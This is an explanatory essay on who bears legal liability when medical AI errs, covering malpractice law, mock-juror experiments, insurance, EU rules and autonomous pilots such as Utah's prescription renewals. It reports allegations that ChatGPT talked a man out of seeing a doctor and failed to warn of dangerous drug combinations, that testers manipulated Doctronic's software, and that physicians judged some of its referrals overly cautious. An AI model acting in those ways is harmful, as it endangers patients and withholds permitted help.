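A hospital may have to pay compensation for a missed tumour even if it used an authorised product and a licensed radiologist signed every report. That risk influences which software hospitals buy, how doctors respond to its advice, and whether companies sell it as a decision aid or as a system that works alone.

### Whom an injured patient can sue

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to show that the doctor's conduct fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard of care is the conduct expected of a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty. A wrong diagnosis is not enough by itself, because competent doctors sometimes misdiagnose patients too.

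An employer also has to pay for its employees' negligence at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. Many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors, but a hospital may still be liable for their negligence if it presented them to patients as its own staff. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by failing to maintain a machine.

Under product liability law, a patient who sues the maker of a product has to prove, in principle, only that the product was defective and caused the injury, not that the maker was careless. But *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) explains that American courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product because it is not a tangible object. Most states also require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design existed, which is difficult for someone who can't see how the software works.

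FDA authorisation rarely protects the makers of medical AI from injury claims. Almost all medical AI reaches the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, and in 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that federal law did not block injury claims over a device cleared that way. In 2008 it held that federal law does block many such claims over devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review.

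### When the doctor's safest choice is not the patient's best

In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out how American malpractice law would probably treat a doctor who gets advice from software. They considered whether the advice was right for the patient, whether it matched the standard of care, and whether the doctor followed it.

| Software's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
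|---|---|---|
| Standard care, right for the patient | No injury, no liability | Injury, doctor probably liable |
| Standard care, wrong for the patient | Injury, doctor probably not liable | No injury, no liability |
| Unusual care, right for the patient | No injury, no liability | Injury, doctor probably not liable |
| Unusual care, wrong for the patient | Injury, doctor probably liable | No injury, no liability |

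On this reading of the law, doctors are liable only when unusual care injures a patient, whatever the software advised. That gives them a reason to reject unusual advice even when it is good. Suppose that the usual dose of a drug fails 40 out of 100 patients and that a higher dose, which the software recommends, would fail only 30. Suppose also that a fifth of the failures at the higher dose lead to a successful claim and none at the usual dose do. A doctor who follows the software would then lose six claims for every 100 patients, while one who prescribes the usual dose would lose none, even though the usual dose fails ten more patients.

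In *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Ridley quotes the three scholars' conclusion that the "safest" way to use medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool". A doctor who uses it only to confirm decisions misses the cases where it could have improved them.

Doctors may also avoid asking for advice that they might have to reject. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes a model by Tinglong Dai and colleagues in which doctors overuse AI when they expect it to agree with them. If they consult it about an uncertain case and then reject its recommendation, they risk creating evidence against themselves. Fear of lawsuits would then lead them to use decision aids in the cases where the aids are least useful.

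The standard of care can change, however. Once enough competent doctors follow software on some question, following it becomes an accepted practice. Ignoring it may eventually count as negligence, but that will probably take longer, because American courts often accept a practice that a respectable minority of doctors still follows. The first doctors to act on unusual advice take the greatest legal risk.

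### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with software

When an American case reaches a jury, the jurors decide whether the doctor acted reasonably. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, therefore tested the three scholars' analysis on the public. In March 2020 they asked roughly 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who treated a woman with ovarian cancer, and analysed 1,356 of the answers. Software recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

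*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans in 2023.

| Software recommended | Doctor gave | Rating in 2020 | Rating in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| High dose | High dose | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| High dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 |
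| Standard dose | High dose | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Participants cared about both the standard of care and the software's advice, since they gave different ratings to the two doctors who chose the standard dose. Rejecting unusual advice gave the doctor no protection, and in 2020 it slightly lowered the rating. If a doctor had the same one-in-ten chance of losing a claim after any injury, the higher dose in the earlier example would lead to three successful claims and the usual dose to four, so the best choice for the patient would also be the safest for the doctor.

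The software's advice made less difference in 2023. The gap between the highest and lowest ratings fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. Some of that change may be because the two surveys recruited people through different companies.

German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors. These doctors judged the hypothetical doctor more leniently than the American public did. They rated accepting the high dose about as reasonable as accepting the standard one, so the public probably doesn't excuse doctors who follow software only because it knows little about medicine.

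A radiologist who misses a bleed is in a different position, because the miss was not a choice of standard care over an alternative. Jurors have to decide whether a careful radiologist would have seen the bleed, and if software detected it, they may well conclude that a careful one would have too.

In a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues had more than 1,300 members of the public read about lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed bleeding in one patient's brain and an abnormality in another's chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI, and the other four varied whether AI software had found what the radiologist missed and whether participants learned the software's error rate.

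Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What participants learned about the software | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of software | Just over 56% |
| It missed the bleed too | 50% |
| It missed the bleed too, and how often its "normal" results are wrong | One third |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

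A radiologist who dismissed a correct warning was therefore in a much worse position than one who had no software. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI is always right, and reports that those who knew its error rate had more sympathy for radiologists who contradicted it.

Jurors in a lawsuit see only a warning that was dismissed and turned out to be correct, so they also need the software's error rates. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and that the software flags 19 of them along with 60 healthy scans. About three-quarters of its warnings are then false alarms, and a radiologist who never dismissed one would send 60 healthy people for further tests. These rates help a juror see why a careful radiologist might dismiss a warning, but they don't show whether there was good reason to dismiss this one.

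Blame also depends on whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the software's result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports an experiment by the same group with 282 participants, in which software had again correctly flagged a brain bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. But reading every scan twice would use up time that the software was supposed to save. The experiment also did not test whether reading twice makes diagnoses more accurate.

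One of the researchers, Grayson Baird, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI and that patients undergo unnecessary tests as a result. Suppose a radiologist fears being sued for dismissing a warning, so a miss feels six times as bad as a false alarm instead of twice as bad. Agarwal and colleagues' threshold for acting then falls from a 33% chance of disease to 14%, and a patient with a 20% chance gets a test that the radiologist would otherwise consider unjustified.

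No patient could sue the radiologists in the experiment with CheXpert. Radiologists might give software more weight in a hospital where they could be sued for ignoring it.

Experiments with mock jurors can show which facts make a doctor look more or less careless, but not how often doctors would lose real cases. Mock jurors read a short summary alone at home, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and discuss the case. Most claims never reach a jury, although lawyers negotiating a settlement consider what a jury might decide. The experiments also start with an injured patient who has sued, so they don't measure how much a decision aid changes the chance of injury. An aid that prevents many injuries could reduce a doctor's total legal risk even if it makes the remaining cases harder to defend.

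### What courts have decided

Court decisions about physical injuries involving software are scarce. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 American cases and studied 51 such decisions, including some outside medicine. Few concerned AI, and the courts did not appear to distinguish it from ordinary software.

Patients who sued software companies often failed because they could not identify a specific flaw in the design. Proving that the software gave a wrong answer was not enough. Patients who sue doctors have trouble proving that the doctor should have known the software was unreliable for them, because software can work well for most people and badly for some.

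The 2023 case *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* is the closest to an ordinary dispute over a decision aid. A young man with a family history of congenital heart defects went for heart screening. The software wrongly classed him as "normal", the doctors followed it, and he died weeks later. The court allowed a trial on the claim that the doctors should have questioned the result or reached the right one themselves. But it dismissed an ordinary negligence claim against the software company, partly because the licence gave the doctors final responsibility for decisions.

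That ruling gives companies a reason to keep a doctor nominally in charge, whether or not the doctor improves the decision. A law firm's commentary, HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, suggests companies could reduce their legal risk by presenting AI in marketing and training as an aid to medical judgement, not a replacement.

Some courts have become more willing to treat software as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character.AI, a company whose chatbot a mother blamed for her son's suicide. But the ruling was preliminary and did not concern a medical product. Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not settled who is liable for autonomous medical AI, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

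### When no clinician has seen the case

Suppose software reports an X-ray as normal, no radiologist looks at it, and the patient turns out to have a tumour. The patient can't hold the hospital liable for a radiologist's careless reading, because there wasn't one. The patient would have to show that the hospital chose or monitored the software badly, that the software was defective, or that its maker was negligent.

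Recent lawsuits are testing legal claims against chatbot companies. Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed a man with a nervous system disorder, wrote him a recovery plan and convinced him that he did not need a doctor. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes a separate suit claiming that ChatGPT was defectively designed and failed to warn a user about dangerous drug combinations. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

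OpenAI's usage policies forbid using ChatGPT for medical or legal advice without a licensed professional, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. The company could therefore argue that a patient who relied on ChatGPT alone broke the rules. The patient could reply that ChatGPT gave the advice anyway.

Mock jurors may also shift blame onto the patient when they can't assign it to the software. In an experiment, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault among the victim, the user, the company deploying the AI and the AI system itself. A third of them assigned some to the AI. After learning that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, they often moved its share to the victim or the user. This can cost victims money, because American courts commonly reduce compensation by the victim's share of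 the fault, and in many states a victim who is mostly to blame gets nothing.

Automation can increase what a software company pays for injuries even when it makes patients safer. Suppose a decision aid is involved in five injuries a year, each costing $1 million, and the hospital's and doctors' insurers pay $4.5 million while the software company pays $0.5 million. If the software works without doctors, it causes four injuries, but the company pays for all of them. Its bill rises by $3.5 million, so it would rather sell the decision aid unless it can charge more for the autonomous version. The hospital could afford to pay more, since the insurers would save $4.5 million on claims and the hospital would save the doctors' time.

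Contracts can change who pays. Mello and Guha recommend indemnity clauses, in which one party promises to cover the other's costs. The software company might pay for errors in the software's output, and the hospital for misusing it. But the two sides have to agree, and the head of the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, describes "a standoff" between hospitals and AI developers over who is responsible for AI agents (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's October 2026 framework on liability also criticizes indemnity clauses that software vendors use.

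### Whether malpractice cover excludes autonomous software

People often say that malpractice insurance does not cover software that decides alone, and Medical Protection's *New position* (2025) is a clear example. Medical Protection, a British mutual that defends and indemnifies doctors in several countries, helps members who use AI, but only if a human remains the decision maker. *New position* excludes "fully autonomous" systems, which it defines as those where a clinician lacks oversight or the final say. A radiologist whose department lets software report normal X-rays alone could easily fall under this exclusion.

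The same document excludes from coverage any treatment outside a doctor's normal specialty if the doctor relied on AI to provide it. This could discourage hospitals from changing which doctors do which work. A family doctor who used software to take over a specialist's work might be uninsured even if they checked every case.

But not every insurer has this exclusion. The American insurer The Doctors Company told Medical Economics (2025) that it had no exclusion for AI and would defend a doctor in a claim where AI played a role, though it said some other insurers were adding special terms. In England, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the public health service, confirms that its schemes apply to care involving AI. Neither organisation said it would pay when software makes a decision without a clinician. Malpractice insurance normally covers the people or organisations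 it names, so a software company needs its own policy. Fortune (2026) reports that Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot, says it has one.

Some of the AI exclusions that people cite are for insurance other than doctors' malpractice policies. According to Fenwick, the generative AI exclusion that an insurance industry body introduced in January 2026 is for general liability policies, which typically cover accidents such as a visitor's fall. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes a broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley, for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and the management of other people's money. Berkley's exclusion could matter to a software company, but it does not show that malpractice policies for doctors exclude AI.

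Insurers have a reason to be cautious about autonomous software even if it is safer than doctors on average. A careless doctor injures a few patients, while a flaw in widely used software could injure patients in hundreds of hospitals before anyone notices. Insurers would then face many claims at once, which is a problem because they rely on most customers not having losses at the same time.

### Europe's new rule for defective software

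Software is a product under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, even when a company supplies it over the internet. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, and lawyers disagree about whether that directive covers software sold on its own.

Injured people have to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, but they do not have to prove that the maker was careless. If a company openly states that its software misses 2% of tumours, and that rate is accurate, a missed tumour might not count as a defect and the patient might have no claim.

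However, the directive makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the injury, the court can presume either one once the patient shows that it is likely. The company can also be liable for defects that later updates introduce.

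The directive would undermine the defence that worked in *Sampson*. A maker cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person, or pay that person less because someone else, such as a doctor who should have noticed the error, also contributed to the injury.

Claims against hospitals and doctors still depend on each country's negligence law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier when AI was involved. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European patient may therefore find it easier to sue the maker of autonomous software than the hospital that used it carelessly.

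### Whoever can prevent the error, or the clinician

Economists who study law often argue that liability should fall on whoever can prevent an injury most cheaply. The AMA similarly argues that responsibility should lie with the party best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AMA also called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients. Doctors would benefit from such laws, but the economic argument doesn't depend on their interests.

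Suppose a flaw in image-reading software causes $10 million of injuries a year. The maker could fix it for $1 million, or radiologists could reread the affected images and catch the errors for $4 million. If only the radiologists are liable, they may spend the $4 million, or nothing if they don't know about the flaw. If the maker is liable, it has good reason to spend the $1 million. But if the errors occur because one hospital changed its scanner settings, that hospital should pay.

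The argument for holding the clinician responsible is that the patient knows whom to sue and the clinician has a personal reason to check each result. Finding the cheapest way to prevent an error can take years of argument about training data and scanner settings. The software company may also control the evidence. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) points out that developers can design the records their future liability will depend on.

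Making doctors liable could also pressure developers indirectly. In the model from *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), doctors underuse AI when their liability is moderate. When their liability is high, the developer has more reason to make its software accurate, and doctors then overuse it.

Holding the doctor solely responsible is reasonable when the doctor has the time and information to catch the error. It is harder to justify when the error looks like any other result, and under full automation there is no clinician to hold responsible. *Locating Liability for Medical AI* (Price and Cohen, 2024) proposes making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries that occur there, if they have access to the information they need. For software that hospitals use, this seems better than either simple rule. The patient has one obvious defendant, and the hospital chooses the software,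 knows its own scanners and can bargain with the maker over who finally pays. The proposal would not help someone who followed a chatbot's advice at home.

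## Cases in which software is allowed to decide alone

Regulators have let software make a few expert decisions without a professional checking each one, and have agreed to allow a few more once the software passes certain tests. These exceptions help show which of the usual reasons for keeping an expert are valid in practice.

| Case | What the software decides | Who checks each decision first | Who answers for errors | Who pays |
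|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye screening, United States | Whether to refer a patient to an eye specialist | Nobody | The maker, if the clinic uses the software as authorised | Medicare and private insurers |
| Chest X-rays, Europe | Whether an X-ray is normal | Nobody, for the X-rays it clears | Hospital or maker, depending on the error | Hospital |
| Prescription renewals, Utah | Whether to renew a prescription | One physician, for now | The company and a named physician | Patient, $4 each |
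| Acne treatment, Utah | Whether to prescribe, and what | Two physicians, for now | The company and a named physician | Patient, from $4.99 a month |
| Small debts, England | What letters and court papers to send | The client, and at first a solicitor | Named solicitors | Client, from £2 a letter |

### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations, but many patients don't get them. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for this damage in an ordinary doctor's office. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. No specialist looks at the photographs before the patient gets the result.

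Michael Abràmoff, the eye specialist who founded the company, published the main trial with colleagues in 2018. They tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. Its results were compared with those of experts at a specialist reading centre, who used wider photographs and three-dimensional scans that the software did not have. Of the 819 patients with usable results, 198 had more than mild disease. The software detected 173 of them (87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%). About 4% of the patients it cleared had more than mild disease. Most of them would have another chance of being diagnosed at the next yearly test, since the disease usually progresses slowly.

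The trial did not test eye specialists on the same patients, so it can't show whether the software is better than them. But for many patients, the realistic alternative to the software is no examination. In the ACCESS trial (Wolf and colleagues, 2024), 164 young people with diabetes either had the software's test at their diabetes clinic or got the usual referral to an eye specialist. All of the first group completed an examination, compared with 22% of the second. Of the 25 people the software referred, 16 saw a specialist.

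The maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the software's errors when clinics use it as authorised, and carries malpractice insurance. Abràmoff has argued that any company selling autonomous software should do the same, because a family doctor who can't read retinal photographs has no way to catch a mistake. A clinic could still be liable for its own errors, such as losing a referral.

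Since 2021, American doctors have had a billing code, CPT 92229, for retinal imaging that software analyses without a clinician. Medicare set a national rate of about $45 in 2022, but uptake has been slow. Kevin Wu and colleagues found 15,097 claims for this code by June 2023 in a large database of American insurance claims, while more than 35 million people in the country have diabetes. The database does not include every patient, but the missing patients cannot explain such a large gap.

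The fixed cost for each clinic is one plausible reason. Suppose a camera and its installation cost $18,000, and the clinic keeps $20 of each fee after paying for the software and staff time. It would then need 900 tests to break even, so a practice with 300 diabetic patients would have to test all of them every year for three years.

### How automating a task can make the specialist more valuable

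The best evidence that full automation can complement an expert comes from an eye clinic in Bangladesh. Abràmoff and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 105 clinic days to run with or without software that could clear patients to leave without seeing a specialist. The clinic completed 1.59 visits per specialist per hour with the software and 1.14 without it, a 40% increase.

A visit counted as complete when the software cleared the patient, so some increase in completed visits was almost guaranteed. The trial also did not track patients' eyesight, and the lead researcher had a financial interest in the product. But the trial does show that the software took work off the specialists instead of adding a step, as CheXpert's predictions did for the radiologists who saw them.

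An invented example shows why this can raise the specialist's value. A specialist has time to examine 24 patients a day, and a quarter of people with diabetes in the area need treatment. Without software, the specialist examines 24 people and finds six to treat. With software that misses nobody, the clinic can screen 72 people and refer 24, of whom 18 need treatment and six are false alarms. The specialist now treats 18 people a day instead of six. The software can't treat anyone, so it adds nothing without the specialist. The two therefore satisfy the inequality that defines complements, even though the software has completely replaced the specialist at screening.

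The result depends on having 72 people to screen. If only 24 come, the software refers eight, and the clinic needs the specialist for a third of the day. The software is then more likely to reduce demand for specialists. Bangladesh has few eye specialists for its population, so demand for them is less likely to fall there than in a city where specialists earn much of their income from routine screening.

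### Normal chest X-rays

Oxipit received European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which signs off an X-ray alone only if it rates the image as highly likely to be normal. Oxipit first runs ChestLink on a hospital's old images, then lets it report new ones while people check the results, and only then lets it work alone.

Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals, using specialist chest radiologists' readings as the standard. It recognised 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images (99.1%) as needing a radiologist. The original hospital reports had identified 72.3% of the abnormal images. That comparison is unfair to the radiologists who wrote the reports, since they may have left out minor or already known abnormalities as irrelevant to the patient's care.

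This caution limits how much work ChestLink can save. Only 120 of the 429 normal images met its confidence threshold, so it could have reported 7.8% of all the X-rays alone. These X-rays are also the quickest to read. If a radiologist takes one minute to read a normal X-ray and three to read an abnormal one, the software would save about 3% of the reading time. It would save much more at a screening clinic where most people are healthy, which helps explain why estimates of the share that software can handle vary so widely.

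There is less evidence from hospitals where ChestLink works alone. When it announced the certificate, Oxipit said the software had processed more than 500,000 X-rays in supervised pilots without a clinically relevant error. But a company's count of its own errors is weak evidence, especially since a missed tumour may not be discovered for years. Hospitals also get no separate fee like the American one for eye screening, so they have to recover the software's cost mainly through the radiologists' time it saves.

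### Two prescription pilots in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to suspend state rules temporarily for a single company. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (January 2026) announced an agreement with Doctronic and described it as the first in the country to let AI legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals.

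A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. Doctronic's software checks a national pharmacy database, asks about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in health, and decides whether to renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't change the dose or start a new drug, and it passes difficult cases to a physician. The list of drugs it can renew originally had 192, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but no controlled substances. The state has since removed two drugs from the list.

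In October 2026 Utah approved a second kind of pilot, in which software from Nolla Health diagnoses mild to moderate acne and prescribes creams and gels. The pilot excludes children, pregnant women and severe cases. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that some patients are already using it.

Patients in Utah's AI pilot for acne prescriptions may not have to visit a doctor, but for now two independent Utah physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Frequently Asked Questions*). This is the first of three stages of physician review described in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) gives the wrong impression that no doctor is involved.

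| Stage | Renewals (Doctronic) | Acne (Nolla Health) |
|---|---|---|
| First | A physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Second | Physicians review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards | Physicians review prescriptions weekly, afterwards |
| Third | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | Physicians review at least 10% of prescriptions each month |
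| Latest reported stage | First | First |

Both pilots therefore use their software as a decision aid. Full automation would begin in the second stage, when a prescription could reach the patient before any physician saw it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic was still in the first stage about seven months into the partnership. Doctronic's 12-month agreement ran until October 2026, and the state has to approve any extension.

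Doctronic originally needed only 250 patients in total to leave the first stage. It now needs 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs and the state's approval. Even this is a small sample for detecting rare harm. If 250 renewals pass without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### How often doctors agreed with the software

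News reports give either 91% or 97% as the rate at which doctors agreed with Doctronic's software. Both figures come from the state's summary of the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians thought renewal was appropriate for 97% of the recommendations.

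The 91% figure is the better measure of agreement. Doctronic sought a second opinion only when the first physician disagreed with the software, so a second opinion could only raise the rate. If both physicians had needed to agree with the software, the rate would have been at most 91%. A third figure, 99.2%, comes from a study Doctronic cited when it applied, which covered urgent care treatment plans, not renewals.

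In the remaining 28% of cases, the software passed the decision to a physician. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physicians thought this was right in 69% of those cases and overly cautious in 31%. Out of 100 requests, the first physician would agree with the software on about 85. The physician would consider it too cautious in nine and not cautious enough in six or seven.

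An agreement rate is a poor way to detect missing information. The physicians judged each renewal from what the software had gathered, so if it had failed to ask about something important, they could miss the same problem. They also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the software as often as with each other, but gives no figures.

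The state also has no consistent standard for how often software must match physicians. Doctronic's signed agreement lists the match rate as a benchmark but sets no minimum. The acne software needs at least 95%. For a pilot that renews psychiatric prescriptions, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% to advance and later more than 99%. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of all three minimums.

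About three months after launch, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* from the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Outside testers had found ways to manipulate the software, but the state thought ordinary patients were unlikely to be harmed. It did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

### What Utah waived and what the medical board wanted

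Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, suspends two kinds of enforcement. The state will not pursue Doctronic for practising without a licence when its software renews prescriptions. If a Doctronic physician has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider, the state also will not enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against the physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal and relying on the software.

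In its FAQ, the state describes the licensing standards for these physicians as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the second waiver. Once physicians stop approving each renewal, a prescription could carry the name of a physician who has never seen the case and whom the licensing division has promised not to discipline for it.

Patients can still sue, but Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing the disclaimer and lifting the limit for renewals. The later acne contract, the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids such disclaimers from the start. The state also requires companies to carry insurance against their AI's errors or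 show that they can pay claims themselves.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. They said they had learned of the pilot only after it began, and that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot was safe because a physician reviewed every renewal. This review is a good reason to let the first stage continue, but it does not justify the later stages. The board and the state have since formed a working group. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) also urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

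Federal law could still be an obstacle. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically lets AI handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

The critics' strongest argument is that the pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not recent blood tests, blood pressure or a new diagnosis of kidney disease. In its May memorandum, the state concedes that such facts matter most for long-term illnesses, the kind the pilot treats, but replies that clinicians often renew prescriptions without them too. Covering doctors approve requests in batches after a brief look, and Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills from their own records.

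The state therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or accept a free video visit, but not require either. Roughly 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and a strict rule might exclude many of them. The recommendation is a reasonable compromise for low-risk drugs. For blood thinners, the same memorandum proposes requiring current laboratory results and regular visits to a physician, which seems to conflict with its claim that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

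Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on other problems. Software could handle every renewal correctly and still leave a patient worse off if nobody does those checks. Utah limits this risk by requiring a visit after a certain number of renewals.

Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* puts the charge at $4 per prescription renewal. That price makes sense only if the software eventually works with little review. Paying a physician $120 an hour to spend two minutes reviewing each renewal would use up the whole fee. Reviewing only a tenth of them would cost an average of 40 cents per renewal.

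### Small debts in England

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which covers England and Wales, authorised Garfield AI as a law firm. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its software reads the invoice, writes to the debtor and prepares the court papers. At launch it charged £2 for a polite reminder and £50 for documents such as a claim form. A lawyer would usually cost too much for such debts, because the winner of a small claim can rarely recover legal fees from the loser.

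The regulator authorised a firm, not the software itself. The firm's named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must have professional insurance like any other. The software may not suggest case law, because language models sometimes make up cases, and it takes a step only after the client approves.

Garfield's co-founder, Philip Young, planned to read everything the software wrote at first and to check only a sample later. A client's approval could then be the only check on a document before it goes out, and most clients can't tell whether a legal claim is sound. The regulator approved Garfield based on its procedures and safeguards, not a trial of its work, so there is much less evidence about the quality of that work than about the eye test.

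### What the exceptions have in common

All five cases exclude situations where missing information would be especially dangerous. The eye test is for people without a previous diagnosis of retinal disease, and the acne software excludes pregnant women. These exclusions support the premise that contextual information matters, but they weaken the inference that an expert must therefore see every case, because a simple rule can often identify the patients who need an expert. The rule works only if the relevant fact is available to the software. ChestLink is the weakest of the five in this respect, because the only warning may be in the request form, as it was for the smoker with the normal X-ray.

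None of these products is designed to automate a whole job. They handle a narrow set of cases or steps and pass the rest on, which supports the premise that automating the last part of a job costs too much. It also shows that a developer can avoid that cost without having a professional review each case. In eye screening and debt recovery, the alternative is often no expert at all, so software slightly worse than a specialist may still be much better than nothing, provided it doesn't draw away people who would otherwise have seen one.

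The law did not require a professional to approve each decision made by the eye test, or by ChestLink under its European authorisation, but someone was still legally responsible for errors. This weakens the premise that legal responsibility requires an expert in every case. An insured company can accept responsibility for the eye test, and named solicitors can accept it for a system whose output they only sample. The law is also not the only obstacle to automation, since American clinics have been free to use the eye test since 2018 and apparently most have not.

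Regulators chose these cases because they seemed unusually safe, so success would be weak evidence that software could decide harder cases alone. The evidence is also uneven, with randomised trials of the eye test but no reported results yet from the Utah pilots for prescriptions that no physician approved first.

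## Whether requiring a professional's approval protects the client

In most of medicine, a licensed person still has to approve software's decisions. Supporters say this protects patients who cannot judge the software themselves. Critics say it mainly protects professionals' incomes, or that approval is often a formality.

### What a licensed person is supposed to add

Patients usually can't tell whether a diagnosis is right, even afterwards, since many would have recovered anyway. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how a market can fail when buyers can't tell good sellers from bad ones. Buyers pay only for average quality, so the best sellers, who have higher costs, leave, and the average gets worse. Licensing limits the damage by keeping out the worst sellers.

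This is a good argument for some standard for software that patients use at home. It is weaker for software that hospitals buy, because a hospital can first test a product on its old images. But a hospital's interests differ from its patients', since it pays for its radiologists' time and may never hear about a missed tumour that another hospital finds three years later. Requiring approval also solves only part of the patient's problem, because a patient who can't judge the software also can't tell whether the radiologist studied the scan or just clicked a button.

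Requiring a licensed person's approval also gives an injured patient someone to hold responsible. A company can accept liability instead, as the maker of the diabetic eye test does, but a careless doctor can lose their licence as well as money. That threat protects patients only if the doctor has a real chance of catching the error.

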